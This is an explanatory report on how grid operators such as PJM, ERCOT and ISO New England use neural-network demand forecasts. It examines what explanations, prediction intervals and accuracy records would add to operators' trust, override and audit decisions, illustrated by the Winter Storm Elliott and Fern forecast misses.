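# Neural network forecasts in power grid control: what operators lose when a forecast cannot be explained

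## How a neural forecast reaches grid decisions, and what an explanation would add

Electricity grids store little of the energy they carry, so supply has to match demand at every moment, but many power plants need hours to start. Grid operators, the organisations that keep supply and demand in balance, therefore choose today which plants will run tomorrow. They base the choice on forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power. Several operators produce these forecasts with neural networks, which are programs whose internal numbers are set by fitting them to past data. These models are usually black boxes, meaning that users can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. Without an explanation, operators may find it harder to judge when to trust a forecast, to override it before it causes a problem, and to audit it afterwards. How much an explanation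 would help depends partly on which decisions use the forecast and how quickly it reaches them.

Grid operators rarely rely on neural networks alone. *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), a working procedure from ISO New England, the grid operator for six north-eastern US states, describes blending neural networks with other models, including one that builds a forecast from similar past days. The New York operator, NYISO, combines neural networks with linear regression to forecast each of eleven zones up to 168 hours ahead. ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, forecasts battery charge and large flexible loads mostly with decision trees and related methods, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It adds a neural network for some extreme weather, when past experience is most limited.

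### From weather data to a start-up order

Under the New England procedures, forecasting staff collect weather forecasts from several vendors on the morning before the forecast day. They compare the forecasts, check each vendor's accuracy over the past seven days, and pick the best available input. They do the same with forecasts of rooftop solar output, which lowers demand on the grid. One command then runs the models. The neural networks take in the current day's demand and a temperature index, which includes humidity in summer. "Fast" versions give extra weight to the last two days of data, while "regular" versions weigh the recent past evenly.

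The published forecast combines several models, which staff weight according to their performance and the weather. They give a model less weight if it has diverged from the others or responded badly to changing weather, and more if it has been accurate and conditions are steady. They can also keep the previous forecast or change the result by hand. The first version goes out by 05:30 and the second by 09:30. A single model can also contain many networks. *Prototype Methodology for 7-Day Probabilistic Load Forecast* (Roberts, 2026) describes New England load models of 25 neural networks each, one for the day's total energy and 24 for its hours. An explanation of one network would therefore cover a small part of what the control room receives.

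Net load is demand minus wind and solar output, which other plants must supply. Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* that most of the skill in a solar forecast beyond about six hours ahead comes from the weather model. Demand and wind forecasts also depend on weather models, so a model that puts a weather front in the wrong place can cause errors in all three forecasts at once.

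The day-ahead market closes to offers at 10:30. ISO New England moved the deadline from 10:00 so that suppliers could use more recent information (ISO New England, 2020). *Day-Ahead Ancillary Services* (Withers, 2026) reports that since 1 March 2025, the software that then clears the market has treated the demand forecast as a constraint and bought enough energy and reserve to meet it. Because software uses the forecast at this step, an explanation would change nothing unless somebody read it before the market cleared.

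People take over again in the afternoon. Under ISO New England's *Perform Reserve Adequacy Analysis* (2024), which predates the market change, suppliers can revise their offers until 14:00, and forecasting staff must finish unit commitment, the choice of which plants to run, by 17:00. The staff compare the forecast with the demand that buyers covered in the market. If the plants already chosen cannot meet the forecast plus reserve, software looks for the extra plants with the lowest start-up and minimum-running costs. Approving the result sends start-up orders to those that are slow to start. The staff who blended the forecast also make these commitments, so they at least know which models they discounted that morning. The shift supervisor in the control room gets a summary and a discussion of the weather, the forecast's current error and the spare capacity.

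Reserve, the capacity held back for forecast errors and equipment failures, depends on the forecast more directly in some places than in others. In New England, the requirement depends mainly on the biggest units that might fail. In Australia, the market operator AEMO's procedure *Load Forecasting* (2023) ties reserve levels to two demand forecasts, one that demand should exceed half the time and one that it should exceed one time in ten.

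Closer to real time, the interval between forecast and action shrinks to minutes. AEMO's system issues a new demand forecast every half hour, and every five minutes for dispatch (the setting of each running plant's output), normally without manual intervention. Five-minute wind and solar forecasts also set the output targets of many large wind and solar farms. The procedure refers to "statistical models" without naming their type. *Evaluation of Neural Network Models for Australian Energy Market Operators Five Minute* (Hagenbuchner and Tsoi, 2016) reviewed neural networks for the same five-minute task. Staff check the forecasts daily for reasonableness, and they review a region's forecast when its error stays above a threshold of 50 to 150 MW for two consecutive half-hours. They could not read a separate explanation for every region every five minutes and still do their other work.

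A useful explanation also changes with the forecast horizon. Itron, a vendor of forecasting software, likens hour-ahead networks to time-series models and day-ahead networks to regression. An hour-ahead forecast relies mostly on recent demand, and a day-ahead forecast mostly on the weather and the calendar. Operators' options differ too. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), writing from the French grid operator RTE, point out that staff can switch line connections quickly, whereas starting production can take a few hours. Doubts about tomorrow evening's forecast are therefore most useful while operators still have time to start a slow plant.

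### Why the weights do not answer "why this number?"

A simple neural network takes a list of inputs, such as tomorrow's temperature, the hour and today's demand. Each unit in its middle layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve *g*, for example one that stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises. The forecast is a weighted sum of the units' outputs:

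forecast = *c* + Σⱼ *v*ⱼ · *g*(*b*ⱼ + Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ)

Training adjusts the constants and weights until the forecasts come close to past demand. Anyone with access to the model can look up every number in this formula. In a linear regression, the temperature coefficient gives the effect of one more degree in megawatts, and it is the same every day. In the network, that effect is Σⱼ *v*ⱼ · *g*′(…) · *w*ⱼᵢ, and the slope *g*′ depends on all the other inputs. A degree of cold may add a great deal at 18:00 on a working day and almost nothing at 03:00, and no single weight holds either figure. Two networks with quite different weights can also give nearly the same forecasts. People who ask "why" are usually comparing the forecast with another number, and the weights don't contain that comparison. Somebody has to run the model again with changed inputs, or apply a method that does so systematically.

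### An invented example

In this invented example, a forecasting model predicts demand of 34,000 MW for 18:00 tomorrow. The control-room operator, who keeps supply and demand in balance, expects 36,000 MW because a cold front is coming. One extra plant could help, but it needs eight hours to start, so the order has to go out by 10:00 tomorrow. The plant would probably not fill the 2,000 MW gap alone, so reserve and faster units would have to supply the rest.

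Four kinds of information could accompany the 34,000 MW, and discussions of explainable forecasting often run them together.

A readable model is a forecasting model whose structure shows how each input changes the forecast. For example, it might start from 31,000 MW for a winter working day at 18:00 and add 3,000 MW for cold. The operator can see the 3,000 MW and judge whether it is enough. Because the model uses this figure to calculate the forecast, the operator sees exactly how much the model adds for cold, though the model may still be wrong about the weather's effect.

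A post-hoc explanation can look identical on a screen, with the same "temperature: +3,000 MW", but a separate method, such as SHAP or LIME, has produced the figure after the forecast by probing a black-box model. This adds a second possible error, because the explanation may not match what the model does. Even a faithful explanation describes only the model. Khan and colleagues found that the ranking of inputs in their solar forecasts shifted when they removed correlated inputs, and they conclude that such attributions are properties of a model and not of the solar plant. An operator who reads "+3,000 MW" therefore learns how the model used the temperature, but not how the cold will affect demand.

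A prediction interval would give the operator a range, say 33,000 to 35,500 MW with 80% probability, but no reason for the forecast. The stated probability also needs checking, since the 80% intervals of Khan and colleagues contained only 64.5% of outcomes before recalibration and 81.7% afterwards. New England's prototype bands show how uncertain a forecast is, not why it came out as it did, although Roberts presents them as a way to "explain our forecast better". One of his methods varies only the weather, so its bands are too narrow to contain the actual demand on days when most of the error comes from the load model itself.

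Lastly, operators can check a model's past accuracy. This takes little effort, and New England's staff review seven days of it before they weight their models. But if those days were mild, a small average error is weak evidence that the forecast will be accurate on the first cold evening of the winter.

### Trust, audit and override

Calibrated trust means relying on a forecast as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. It requires an estimate of the error under conditions like tomorrow's, and a warning when the inputs lie outside the range of the training data. In *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, slides from ERCOT, Tirupati and Fu (2025) cite a principle from the US standards institute NIST that a system should detect when it lacks the confidence or the data to give reliable results. A good prediction interval and a record of accuracy by weather type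 might meet that need without an explanation of the forecast. Explanations help when they reveal that the model has left something out, but they could do harm if a plausible one led staff to accept a bad number. This would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Auditors reconstruct, days or years later, how a forecast was produced and who relied on it. They need the inputs as they stood at the time, the version of each model, the weights that staff gave the models, and every manual change with its reason. Tirupati and Fu list "reproducible", "interpretable" and "traceable" among the requirements for grid software, and their reasons include regulatory compliance and legal disputes. In New England, staff archive the approved commitment cases and log every cancelled start, but the published steps for adjusting the demand forecast do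 not include recording the reason. An explanation of the neural network would not supply that reason, because staff make the adjustment themselves.

Overriding a forecast means replacing it, adjusting it, or refusing the action based on it. This takes authority, another number to use instead, and enough time for the change to matter. The person also has to know whether the forecast already accounts for the reason for their doubt. Marot and colleagues add that any assistant for control rooms should make it clear who is in charge and give operators what they need to explain their own decisions. In the invented case, the plant had to start at 10:00, so an explanation that arrived at noon would be too late to help the operator, though an auditor could still make full use of it.

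### Choosing between 34,000 and 36,000 MW

To choose well, the operator would have to know:

- which weather forecast went into the model, and whether the front is in it;
- if it is, how much demand the model added for the cold, and whether forecasting staff have already added more by hand;
- whether the training data contain evenings this cold, and how large the errors were on them;
- how often the operator's own corrections have been right in such weather;
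- whether the front will also raise wind output, which would lower net load;
- how much reserve and quick-starting capacity is available if 36,000 MW turns out to be right.

The operator needs an explanation of the model only to learn how much it added for the cold. A log of inputs shows whether the forecast includes the front, and error records and plant data answer most of the other questions. If the model has already added 3,000 MW for the front, the operator's extra 2,000 MW may count the same cold twice. If the model has added only 500 MW, the operator's objection looks strong. The weather input may also be wrong, since Roberts reports that temperature forecasts for severe cold tend to run too high, which would make a demand forecast too low.

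Suppose the operator stays with 34,000 MW and demand reaches 36,000 MW. The operator then uses reserves, quick-starting units and any imports it can get. If New England's staff find a shortage even with every available plant committed, they use emergency measures for a capacity deficiency. In the worst case, a grid operator has to disconnect customers.

If the operator starts the plant and demand stays at 34,000 MW, the loss is smaller. The plant earns a start-up fee and runs in place of cheaper plants, at or above its minimum output, for its minimum running time. The start may also be hard to cancel. When a gas plant ordered after the day-ahead market has already bought its fuel, ISO New England cancels the start only for reliability. Repeated caution also affects prices. Potomac Economics' *EMM Comments on DASI Filing* (2023), from New England's external market monitor, counts about 3,000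 hours a year of extra commitments to secure fast reserve, and argues that they depress prices and weaken the incentive to invest in flexible plants. Forecast errors did not cause those commitments, but starting an unneeded plant on a wrong forecast would also lower prices.

The New England procedures do not give a dollar cost for either mistake. The closest public figure comes from New England's internal market monitor. Withers reports its estimate that buying reserve and forecast cover through the new market added $921 million in costs from March 2025 to January 2026, about 9% of wholesale energy and reserve costs. That figure covers the whole arrangement and does not isolate the cost of wrong forecasts.

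Starting the plant is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *S*, where *p* is the probability that the grid will need the plant, *L* is the loss the plant would then prevent, and *S* is the cost of starting it. With an invented *S* of $200,000 and *L* of $4 million, the break-even probability is 5%. An operator who puts the chance of 36,000 MW at 20% should therefore start the plant, whether or not the forecast is explained. An explanation would change the decision only if it lowered that chance below 5%, for instance by showing that the model had already fully accounted for the front.

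## What grid operators say and do about opaque forecasts

The most direct evidence on how grid staff regard opaque tools comes from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid. NERC surveyed 47 respondents and held interviews for a November 2024 white paper on artificial intelligence in grid operations. Respondents scored possible uses of AI from 0 to 5. Demand forecasting scored highest, with a mean of 2.83, slightly above the midpoint of 2.5. Respondents split almost evenly on whether they would know when a tool had given them a bad answer.

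With so few respondents, these figures are rough. If NERC had drawn the 47 at random from all grid staff, an even split would put the true share between about 36% and 64%. People who answer a survey about AI are probably also more interested in it than their colleagues are. The ranking of uses is even less certain. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the mean of 2.83 would have a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, and a use that scored a few tenths lower might come first in another sample. The survey shows that doubt about spotting bad answers is common among the people who replied, but it didn't measure how often they miss one. Measuring that would require giving staff a set of forecasts, some of them known to be bad, and counting how many of the bad ones they caught.

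NERC's interviews showed that some users did not know their forecasting tool used AI, so their opinions about "AI" may say little about the forecasts they use every day. Similarly, ERCOT staff may have stopped thinking of a familiar forecasting tool as AI. In *Board Education*, Woodfin and Billo (2024) told ERCOT's board that its in-house seven-day demand forecasts use neural networks and linear regression. Eight months later, Tirupati and Fu's list of ERCOT's operational uses of AI included battery and flexible-load forecasts but not the seven-day forecast.

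### Checking the answer without following the calculation

NERC compares AI tools with state estimation, a calculation that control rooms already rely on. A state estimator takes measurements of voltage and power flow from across the grid, which contain errors and gaps, and finds the condition of the grid that fits them best. In its standard form, it chooses the state *x* that minimises

Σᵢ (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*))² / σᵢ²

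where *z*ᵢ is what meter *i* reads, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is what it should read if the grid is in state *x*, and σᵢ is the typical error of that meter. The difference that remains for each meter, *z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*), is its residual. A large residual suggests a faulty meter or a mistake about which lines are connected, and the software raises an alarm. Engineers can check the answer this way without following the calculation that produced it.

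A demand forecast for 18:00 tomorrow has no such residual until that time, when it is too late to start a slow plant. Until then, staff have to use substitutes, such as whether the forecast has tracked demand so far today, whether other models agree with it, and how it has performed in similar weather. NERC's comparison therefore supports better checks on forecasts at least as much as it supports explanations of them.

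### How PJM and ERCOT work with neural forecasts

MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, uses a neural network for its seven-day demand forecast. PJM, whose region stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, blends several models and lets control-room operators refine the result. According to PJM Inside Lines' *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*, many of PJM's eight models are neural networks, including the basic one for average days.

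PJM's operators choose among these models by the weather, and *Load Forecasting Overview* (Anastasio, 2018) gives the rules of thumb. When the weather changes suddenly or temperatures are extreme, one of two models that PJM has set up for such conditions may do better. In high humidity or strong wind, operators can use a network that takes in a humidity or wind-chill index instead of temperature. On holidays, they can use a program that suggests similar past days and lets them pick one. The blended models, which give the most weight to whichever models have done best, perform best on average.

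These choices give operators some of what an explanation would provide. If the humidity network forecasts more demand than the temperature network on a muggy afternoon, humidity is a likely reason for the gap, although the two networks may also differ in other ways. A similar past day is easier to interpret, since the operator can look up the actual demand on that date. The operator can then compare a neural network's forecast with that figure, though this does not show how the network reached its forecast.

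Operators can also check forecasts against what they know about demand. PJM (2023) plotted weekday daytime demand against temperature for the year to July 2022 and found that demand was most sensitive on hot days, when one degree Fahrenheit changed it by about 2,600 MW. In the flattest part of the curve, a degree changed it by about 400 MW. If two weather vendors differ by two degrees on a hot afternoon, an operator can expect the demand forecasts based on them to differ by roughly 5,200 MW. If a network's forecast barely changed between the two temperatures, the operator would have reason to suspect it, even without seeing the network's weights.

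The operators then change the numbers by hand. PJM (2020) described them modifying the current and next-day forecasts "based on experience and judgement", and its 2023 slides described them doing so throughout the shift. PJM uses the hourly forecast to decide which plants to start and whether to approve maintenance outages. It also joins recent measured demand to the hourly forecast with a smooth curve to produce a new five-minute forecast for the next six hours. That forecast mainly feeds the software that dispatches plants, so an operator's correction to the hourly forecast can soon affect automatic dispatch.

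PJM's day-ahead market is an exception because it clears on the demand that buyers bid for, not on PJM's own forecast. An unexplained error in that forecast would therefore not enter the market directly, though it could still affect the commitments PJM makes for reliability. New England's day-ahead market, by contrast, now has to cover the operator's forecast.

ERCOT gives its operators four forecasts, labelled E, E1, E2 and E3, which it produces by running one in-house model with different weather forecasts. E and E1 each use a single weather source for the whole of Texas. E2 uses the most extreme weather forecast for each zone for the next day, and E3 does the same for four or more days ahead. Suppose that E is 34,000 MW and E1 is 36,000 MW for the same hour. Woodfin and Billo state that only the weather forecasts differ between runs, so the whole 2,000 MW gap must come from them. An operator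 can learn this by comparing the two numbers, without SHAP or any other explanation method.

When E and E1 agree, however, the operator learns little about the model, since a flaw in it would push both forecasts the same way. The two forecasts built into ERCOT's control software offer a better check because they come from other models. ERCOT averages them with its own four, giving each forecast equal weight. In June 2024 it was also adding a forecast from an outside vendor.

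ERCOT's practice also shows how an operator could misread a forecast that the model calculated correctly. Some large customers cut their demand when prices are high or supplies are tight. ERCOT generally leaves these cuts out of its published forecasts because it wants customers to see the coming shortage and respond to it. If they do, demand comes in below the forecast, and somebody who did not know the policy could take this for an error in the model. That person would need a note on what the forecast leaves out, because attributions for temperature and time of day would not correct the mistake.

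### Reviewing the errors afterwards

At PJM, forecasting staff review error figures every day and write an explanation of the forecast's performance every month. They also retrain the neural networks routinely and run backcasts. ERCOT defines a backcast as a run of its current forecasting model with the actual weather in place of the forecast weather. Staff can then split an error into two parts:

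forecast − actual = (forecast − backcast) + (backcast − actual)

The first part comes from the weather forecast and the second from the demand model. If demand reached 36,000 MW in the earlier invented example and the backcast were 35,500 MW, the weather forecast would account for 1,500 MW of the shortfall and the model for 500 MW, so staff would know to check their weather source first.

A backcast comes too late to help staff decide whether to override that day's forecast, but it can change how much they trust the model next time. It is less reliable as an audit record, because if ERCOT had retrained the model in the meantime, the backcast would test the new version instead of the one that produced the original forecast. PJM preserves another part of the record by saving and posting its forecasts at 15 and 45 minutes past each hour. Auditors can see from these snapshots that a forecast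 changed, but not why it changed.

### Thirty years without explanations

Utilities have run neural demand forecasts since the 1990s, generally without explanations of individual forecasts, so a sceptic could reasonably conclude that utilities do not need explanations. In *ANNSTLF* (1997), Khotanzad and colleagues described a neural forecasting system that 32 utilities in the United States and Canada were using. The system combined several networks to capture different trends in demand and adjusted their weights as new data came in. The researchers reported tests on data from ten utilities.

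In *Neural Networks for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, Hippert, Pedreira and Souza (2001) examined how networks were designed and tested in papers from 1991 to 1999, to see why some researchers remained sceptical about using them to forecast load. Many of the networks seemed too large for the data available, which makes it easy to fit past demand closely but forecast new demand badly. Many of the tests were also too weak to show that the networks beat simpler methods. A utility could answer both criticisms with better testing, without having to explain individual forecasts.

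Accuracy was probably a large part of why operators accepted the models. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Develop Electricity Load Forecasts*, in the trade magazine POWER, calls neural networks the most successful method for the task and credits machine learning with handling the complicated relationship between weather and demand. Staff also get unusually quick feedback on demand forecasts, because they can score an hourly forecast for the next day when that day comes, which gives them 8,760 results a year for each region. Under the PJM and ERCOT procedures, there are also alternative forecasts to choose from and people with the authority to change the result. No comparison separates the effect of these safeguards from that of accuracy, so their importance is inferred from how the operators work.

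Operators' choices are also some evidence of acceptance. According to ERCOT's *Load Forecasting Overview* (2019), operators picked the active forecast from seven models, five in-house and two older, and had an in-house model active more than 90% of the time. That shows which models they relied on, but not whether they switched at the right moments. They may have had good reasons to prefer the in-house models, or they may mostly have left the usual one running.

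Utilities have long used neural forecasts without explaining them. Whether explanations would have prevented some of the errors is unknown, because the utilities did not run the same forecasts with and without them.

The record may also be a poorer guide to the future, because demand has changed. Woodfin and Billo describe most past demand as passive: it depended mainly on the weather, the hour and the day of the week. A growing share now responds to prices and shortages, under rules that vary between the customers who control it and change over time. In PJM's Mid-Atlantic region, rooftop solar has lowered midday demand in April over several years. Changes like these can make both a neural network's training data and an operator's experience out of date, so the operator's check on the forecast becomes less reliable at the same time as the model does.

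### Stated needs and demonstrated ones

People in several parts of the industry have said that explanations are necessary. In 2020, Marot and colleagues called explainability "a must", along with coordination, responsibility and accountability, and said that only humans could reasonably provide these at the time.

*The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by Marot, Bessa and colleagues, reports a broader survey by a working group of CIGRE, an international association of power-grid engineers. In late 2022 and early 2023, the group asked 109 participants from 26 countries where their organisations used or planned to use machine learning and what stood in their way. It also sent a questionnaire to five system operators and one vendor, and studied renewable forecasting as one of five use cases. The survey is more than twice the size of NERC's, but only 58 of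 the participants were system operators, so its results mix the views of grid operators with those of others. The group also warns that less human oversight could leave staff with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven results affect operations. It takes this concern from the World Economic Forum's work on financial markets rather than from a grid failure.

In its August 2025 paper on machine learning, ERCOT blamed slow adoption partly on problems with interpretability. It said power-system experts may hesitate to trust recommendations they cannot understand, especially where reliability is at stake. Yet interpretability is not in the paper's table of eight barriers to machine learning at ERCOT. The table includes cost, staff training, security rules and poor data, and ERCOT said fixing the data should be its top priority. PJM was also cautious about the pace of adoption. *Insights from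 PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five needs that a company must meet to deploy AI and keep it working.

Tirupati and Fu go further and list benefits of explaining forecasts of large flexible loads, such as data centres that cut their consumption when power is expensive. They say staff could build more accurate models if they could see how price, weather and time of day affect these customers. This is plausible, since an attribution might show, for example, that a model was ignoring prices. But to demonstrate the benefit, ERCOT would have to compare forecast errors before and after staff made changes based on such explanations, and the presentation contains no such comparison. Staff can also look for the cause of an error without attributions. Butler's *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* lists examining the days with the largest errors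 among the next steps for ERCOT's statistical model of the same loads.

NERC's near-even split comes closer to showing a need, because the respondents were describing their own ability to recognise a bad answer. However, they lack a warning, and ERCOT's 2025 paper proposes a tool that would provide one. It would learn which weather patterns tend to produce large errors in the net load forecast and alert operators when such a pattern is coming. The alert would be less useful for liability and record-keeping, which NERC also raises, because it would not document how anyone had arrived at the forecast.

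## Missed forecasts and manual corrections in operating records

In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought severe cold to the eastern United States, and most grid operators in its path underestimated how much electricity their customers would use. NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, investigated the event, and PJM published its own analysis. Their reports are detailed enough to let us ask what staff would have learned from an explanation of the forecasts, and whether they would have learned it in time.

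### Winter Storm Elliott

FERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) compared eight grid operators' forecasts with actual peak demand on 23 and 24 December. The operators had forecast each peak four, three, two and one days ahead, and only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high. The average absolute error was about 11.3% for 23 December and 8.5% for 24 December, while many of the operators normally aim for 3% or less. Power Magazine reported that the worst day-ahead forecast for 23 December was 11.6% too low. The errors were not independent, because all eight operators faced the same storm, but a fault in one company's model could not have caused them all.

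PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) gives a forecast peak of 126,968 MW for 23 December and an actual peak of 136,010 MW, a miss of about 9,000 MW or 6.6%. For 24 December, PJM forecast 121,723 MW and demand reached 131,113 MW, a miss of 7.2%. The actual figures include demand that customers cut at PJM's request. The forecasts came from PJM's blend of models, so the figures do not show how much of the error was due to its neural networks.

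The cold itself was no surprise. The National Weather Service warned on 14 December of temperatures far below normal, and PJM's weather staff emailed its control room on 19 December about coming blizzards and extreme cold. PJM issued a cold weather advisory the next morning. Yet its demand forecast hardly moved until the evening peak had almost arrived. Sotkiewicz (2023), in *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, a set of slides critical of PJM, listed the successive forecasts for both peaks:

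| Peak | Forecast issued | Forecast (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 18:00 | 22 December, 05:45 | 123,499 | −9.3% |
| | 22 December, 11:45 | 125,821 | −7.6% |
| | 23 December, 11:45 | 125,475 | −7.9% |
| | 23 December, 17:45 | 130,409 | −4.3% |
| 24 December, 08:00 | 23 December, 05:45 | 119,745 | −8.6% |
| | 23 December, 11:45 | 119,837 | −8.6% |
| | 23 December, 17:45 | 120,177 | −8.3% |
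| | 23 December, 23:45 | 126,155 | −3.7% |
| | 24 December, 05:45 | 129,244 | −1.4% |

By 17:45 on 23 December, PJM had raised its forecast for that evening by about 4,900 MW since midday, but its forecast for the next morning by only 340 MW. The larger correction for the morning came some time in the next six hours. PJM would have come closer by simply adding the evening's error to the morning forecast. The midday forecast for the evening peak turned out to be 10,724 MW too low, and raising the midday forecast for the next morning by the same amount gives 130,561 MW, within 500 MW of the actual peak. This calculation benefits from hindsight, because errors do not always carry over from one day to the next. But it shows that staff could have found a good correction by comparing the forecast with actual demand, without knowing how the model worked internally.

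Even that correction would have come late for plants that needed to buy gas. According to Sotkiewicz's slides, traders bought gas for 24 to 27 December on the morning of 23 December, when PJM's forecast for the next day was still more than 11,000 MW too low. FERC found that many gas-fired plants had not arranged fuel in advance, and that no fuel was available by the time grid operators told them to run.

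At 16:17 on 23 December, before the evening peak, demand was rising faster than plants could follow, and PJM's control room called on fast reserve. At 17:30 it ordered plants to run at their emergency maximum and told customers with demand-reduction contracts to cut back. It expected these customers to reduce demand by 4,336 MW but later estimated that they had reduced it by about 1,100 MW. The next morning it warned that it might lower the voltage across its grid, and it cut exports to neighbours who were also short of power. PJM did not have to disconnect customers, but operators to its south did. Disconnections across the eastern grid, made at different times, totalled more than 5,400 MW, the largest planned cut in that grid's history.

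Plant outages contributed more to the emergency than the forecast error did. About 47,000 MW of PJM's generation was unavailable for the morning peak on 24 December, five times the size of the forecast error. PJM had expected to have about 155,700 MW available that day. Had it known the true peak of 131,113 MW in advance, it would still have expected some 24,600 MW to spare, before exports and required reserves. Utility Dive quoted PJM officials as saying that they had underestimated the peak by about 10% but believed they had a surplus. A perfect demand forecast might have led PJM to call on a few more plants early enough for them to buy gas, but it would not have warned PJM that a quarter of its plants were about to fail.

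### What an explanation would have shown

PJM had trained its forecasting models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and both the cold on 23 December and the demand that followed were outside the range of that data. The lowest demand on Saturday 24 December was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years. The training period included three Christmas Eves, none on a Saturday and one in the first year of the pandemic. Most of the operators in FERC's inquiry used about three years of past demand data, and one faced temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows.

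Demand can also respond differently to extreme cold than to ordinary cold. Homes with heat pumps switch to electric resistance heating when the pumps can no longer keep up, and FERC noted that hourly demand at −10°F can reach four times its level at 32°F. A rapid fall in temperature raises demand further, because heaters that usually switch on and off have to run continuously.

An invented example shows how a neural network can miss such a change. Suppose a network has learned from winters no colder than 15°F that each degree of cooling adds 500 MW. If its units rise in a straight line above their thresholds, it may go on adding 500 MW per degree at 5°F. If backup heating has raised the true figure to 900 MW, the forecast at 5°F will be

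(900 − 500) × (15 − 5) = 4,000 MW

too low. A faithful attribution would report what the network did, perhaps "temperature: +15,000 MW". That is a large number, and it could easily reassure an operator that the model had taken full account of the cold. To see that it was too small, the operator would need a separate estimate of what the cold should add. A warning that 5°F lay outside the training data would have been more useful, and a program could produce one by comparing the weather forecast with the coldest days in the record.

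An attribution for the holiday looks more promising. PJM named the holiday as one of the two main causes of its error because holidays usually lower demand, and most operators in the inquiry also expected lower demand. If a screen had shown "holiday: −6,000 MW", an operator might have asked whether closed offices would reduce demand that much when homes were heating at full power. Sotkiewicz gave similar advice: "Forget about the calendar…look at the weather". None of the reports gives the size of the holiday effect in PJM's model, so it may have been too small for operators to notice.

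Staff could also have looked for a similar day in the past. Sotkiewicz pointed to 30 January 2014, when comparable temperatures brought PJM's demand to 136,437 MW, within 500 MW of the peak on 23 December. The 2014 date was too old to be in the training data. It was also an ordinary Thursday, and Sotkiewicz chose it after the event, so an operator on 22 December might reasonably have preferred a milder holiday as a guide to the next day. Even so, staff who checked the 2014 date would have seen that similar cold had taken demand about 10,000 MW above the current forecast.

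The inquiry lists inaccurate weather forecasts as another possible cause of the low demand forecasts. But operators who reran their forecasts with the actual temperatures, a test called a backcast, still got the wrong result, so at least part of the error came from the demand models or from missing inputs. FERC's staff suggested that operators consider a wider range of outcomes for both demand and plant failures several days before extreme cold. A prediction interval would help with this more than an attribution would, if it widened when the inputs fell outside the range of the training data.

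### Winter Storm Fern

In January 2026, PJM made the opposite mistake and forecast too much demand. Monitoring Analytics' *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), a presentation from PJM's independent market monitor, shows that PJM expected demand to exceed its all-time winter peak of 147,000 MW during the storm. Demand stayed below 140,000 MW, so the forecast for the highest hour must have been at least 7,000 MW too high. The storm still produced two of PJM's ten highest winter peaks. RTO Insider's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that PJM officials told a members' committee that load forecast errors had been relatively high.

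PJM suggested that the weather forecast had been much too cold and that buildings had closed. The Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026), an article on PJM's own review, reported that temperatures from 26 to 30 January were warmer than expected and that closed schools, government buildings and offices also lowered demand. Neither account gives the share of the error due to weather or to closures.

If the weather forecast was too cold, a faithful attribution would have shown that cold had added a lot to the model's forecast, but not that the temperature staff had given the model was wrong. Staff would have had a better chance of spotting the error by comparing forecasts from different weather vendors, or by running the model with each vendor's temperatures, as ERCOT does.

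The closures are a different problem. A model given only the date treats a Tuesday as a working day, even if most offices and schools are shut. An attribution cannot include "closures" if the model has no such input, but it might show "working day: +5,000 MW" (an invented figure). An operator who had heard about the closures would know that this was too high, though not by how much. The explanation could then help the operator combine the forecast with news that the model did not have. The 2020 lockdowns created the same problem for months, because working days no longer resembled those in earlier data. Staff knew without an attribution that people were at home, but they needed data on how much electricity people used there, which arrived as the weeks passed.

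Micek (2026) reported on 26 January that PJM and MISO were forecasting record winter demand and that next-day power had traded at $1,300 per megawatt-hour at PJM's western hub. PJM scheduled plants early because it was unsure about gas supplies and how some plants would start in the cold. It also limited the use of oil-fired plants to save oil for the forecast peaks. Some of that caution was probably unnecessary in hindsight, but a joint review by FERC and NERC found generator outages as large as those in the cold of January 2025, and NERC's chief executive said the system had come "close to the edge". PJM's forecast was 7,000 MW too high, which left it with extra capacity that it could have needed if more plants had failed.

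ERCOT's forecasts went wrong in the same directions. During Elliott, its peak demand exceeded forecasts by 13,000 MW, according to an energy analyst quoted in Utility Dive. During Fern, demand was lower than ERCOT had first forecast, and ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) lists increased cloud cover as one reason. Staff who had learned from Elliott to distrust low forecasts in severe cold would have been wrong to raise the Fern forecast.

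### Why event reports are a biased sample

Investigators write event reports about days that went badly. Between 1 and 23 December 2022, PJM's error for the daily peak exceeded its 3% target only once. Reports on Elliott therefore contain little about the other days, when an operator who distrusted the model would usually have made the forecast worse. They also leave out near-failures, because if somebody recognised a bad forecast and corrected it in time, there would be no emergency to investigate. The clearest evidence that explanations or human judgement work would then be in the control room's own logs.

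The people who write the reports also have their own interests. When PJM presented its findings in July 2023, it was in settlement talks over penalties from the storm. PJM staff asked participants to avoid the issues behind those disputes, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023). PJM's analysis called its plan for 23 December "prudent", while Sotkiewicz accused PJM of failing to match the weather with past weather and of ordering plants too late. They also differ on what PJM did beforehand. Sotkiewicz's slides show no orders on 22 December to start plants for extra capacity the next day, but PJM reported scheduling another 3,168 MW in its reliability runs after the market closed. The two may be counting different kinds of order.

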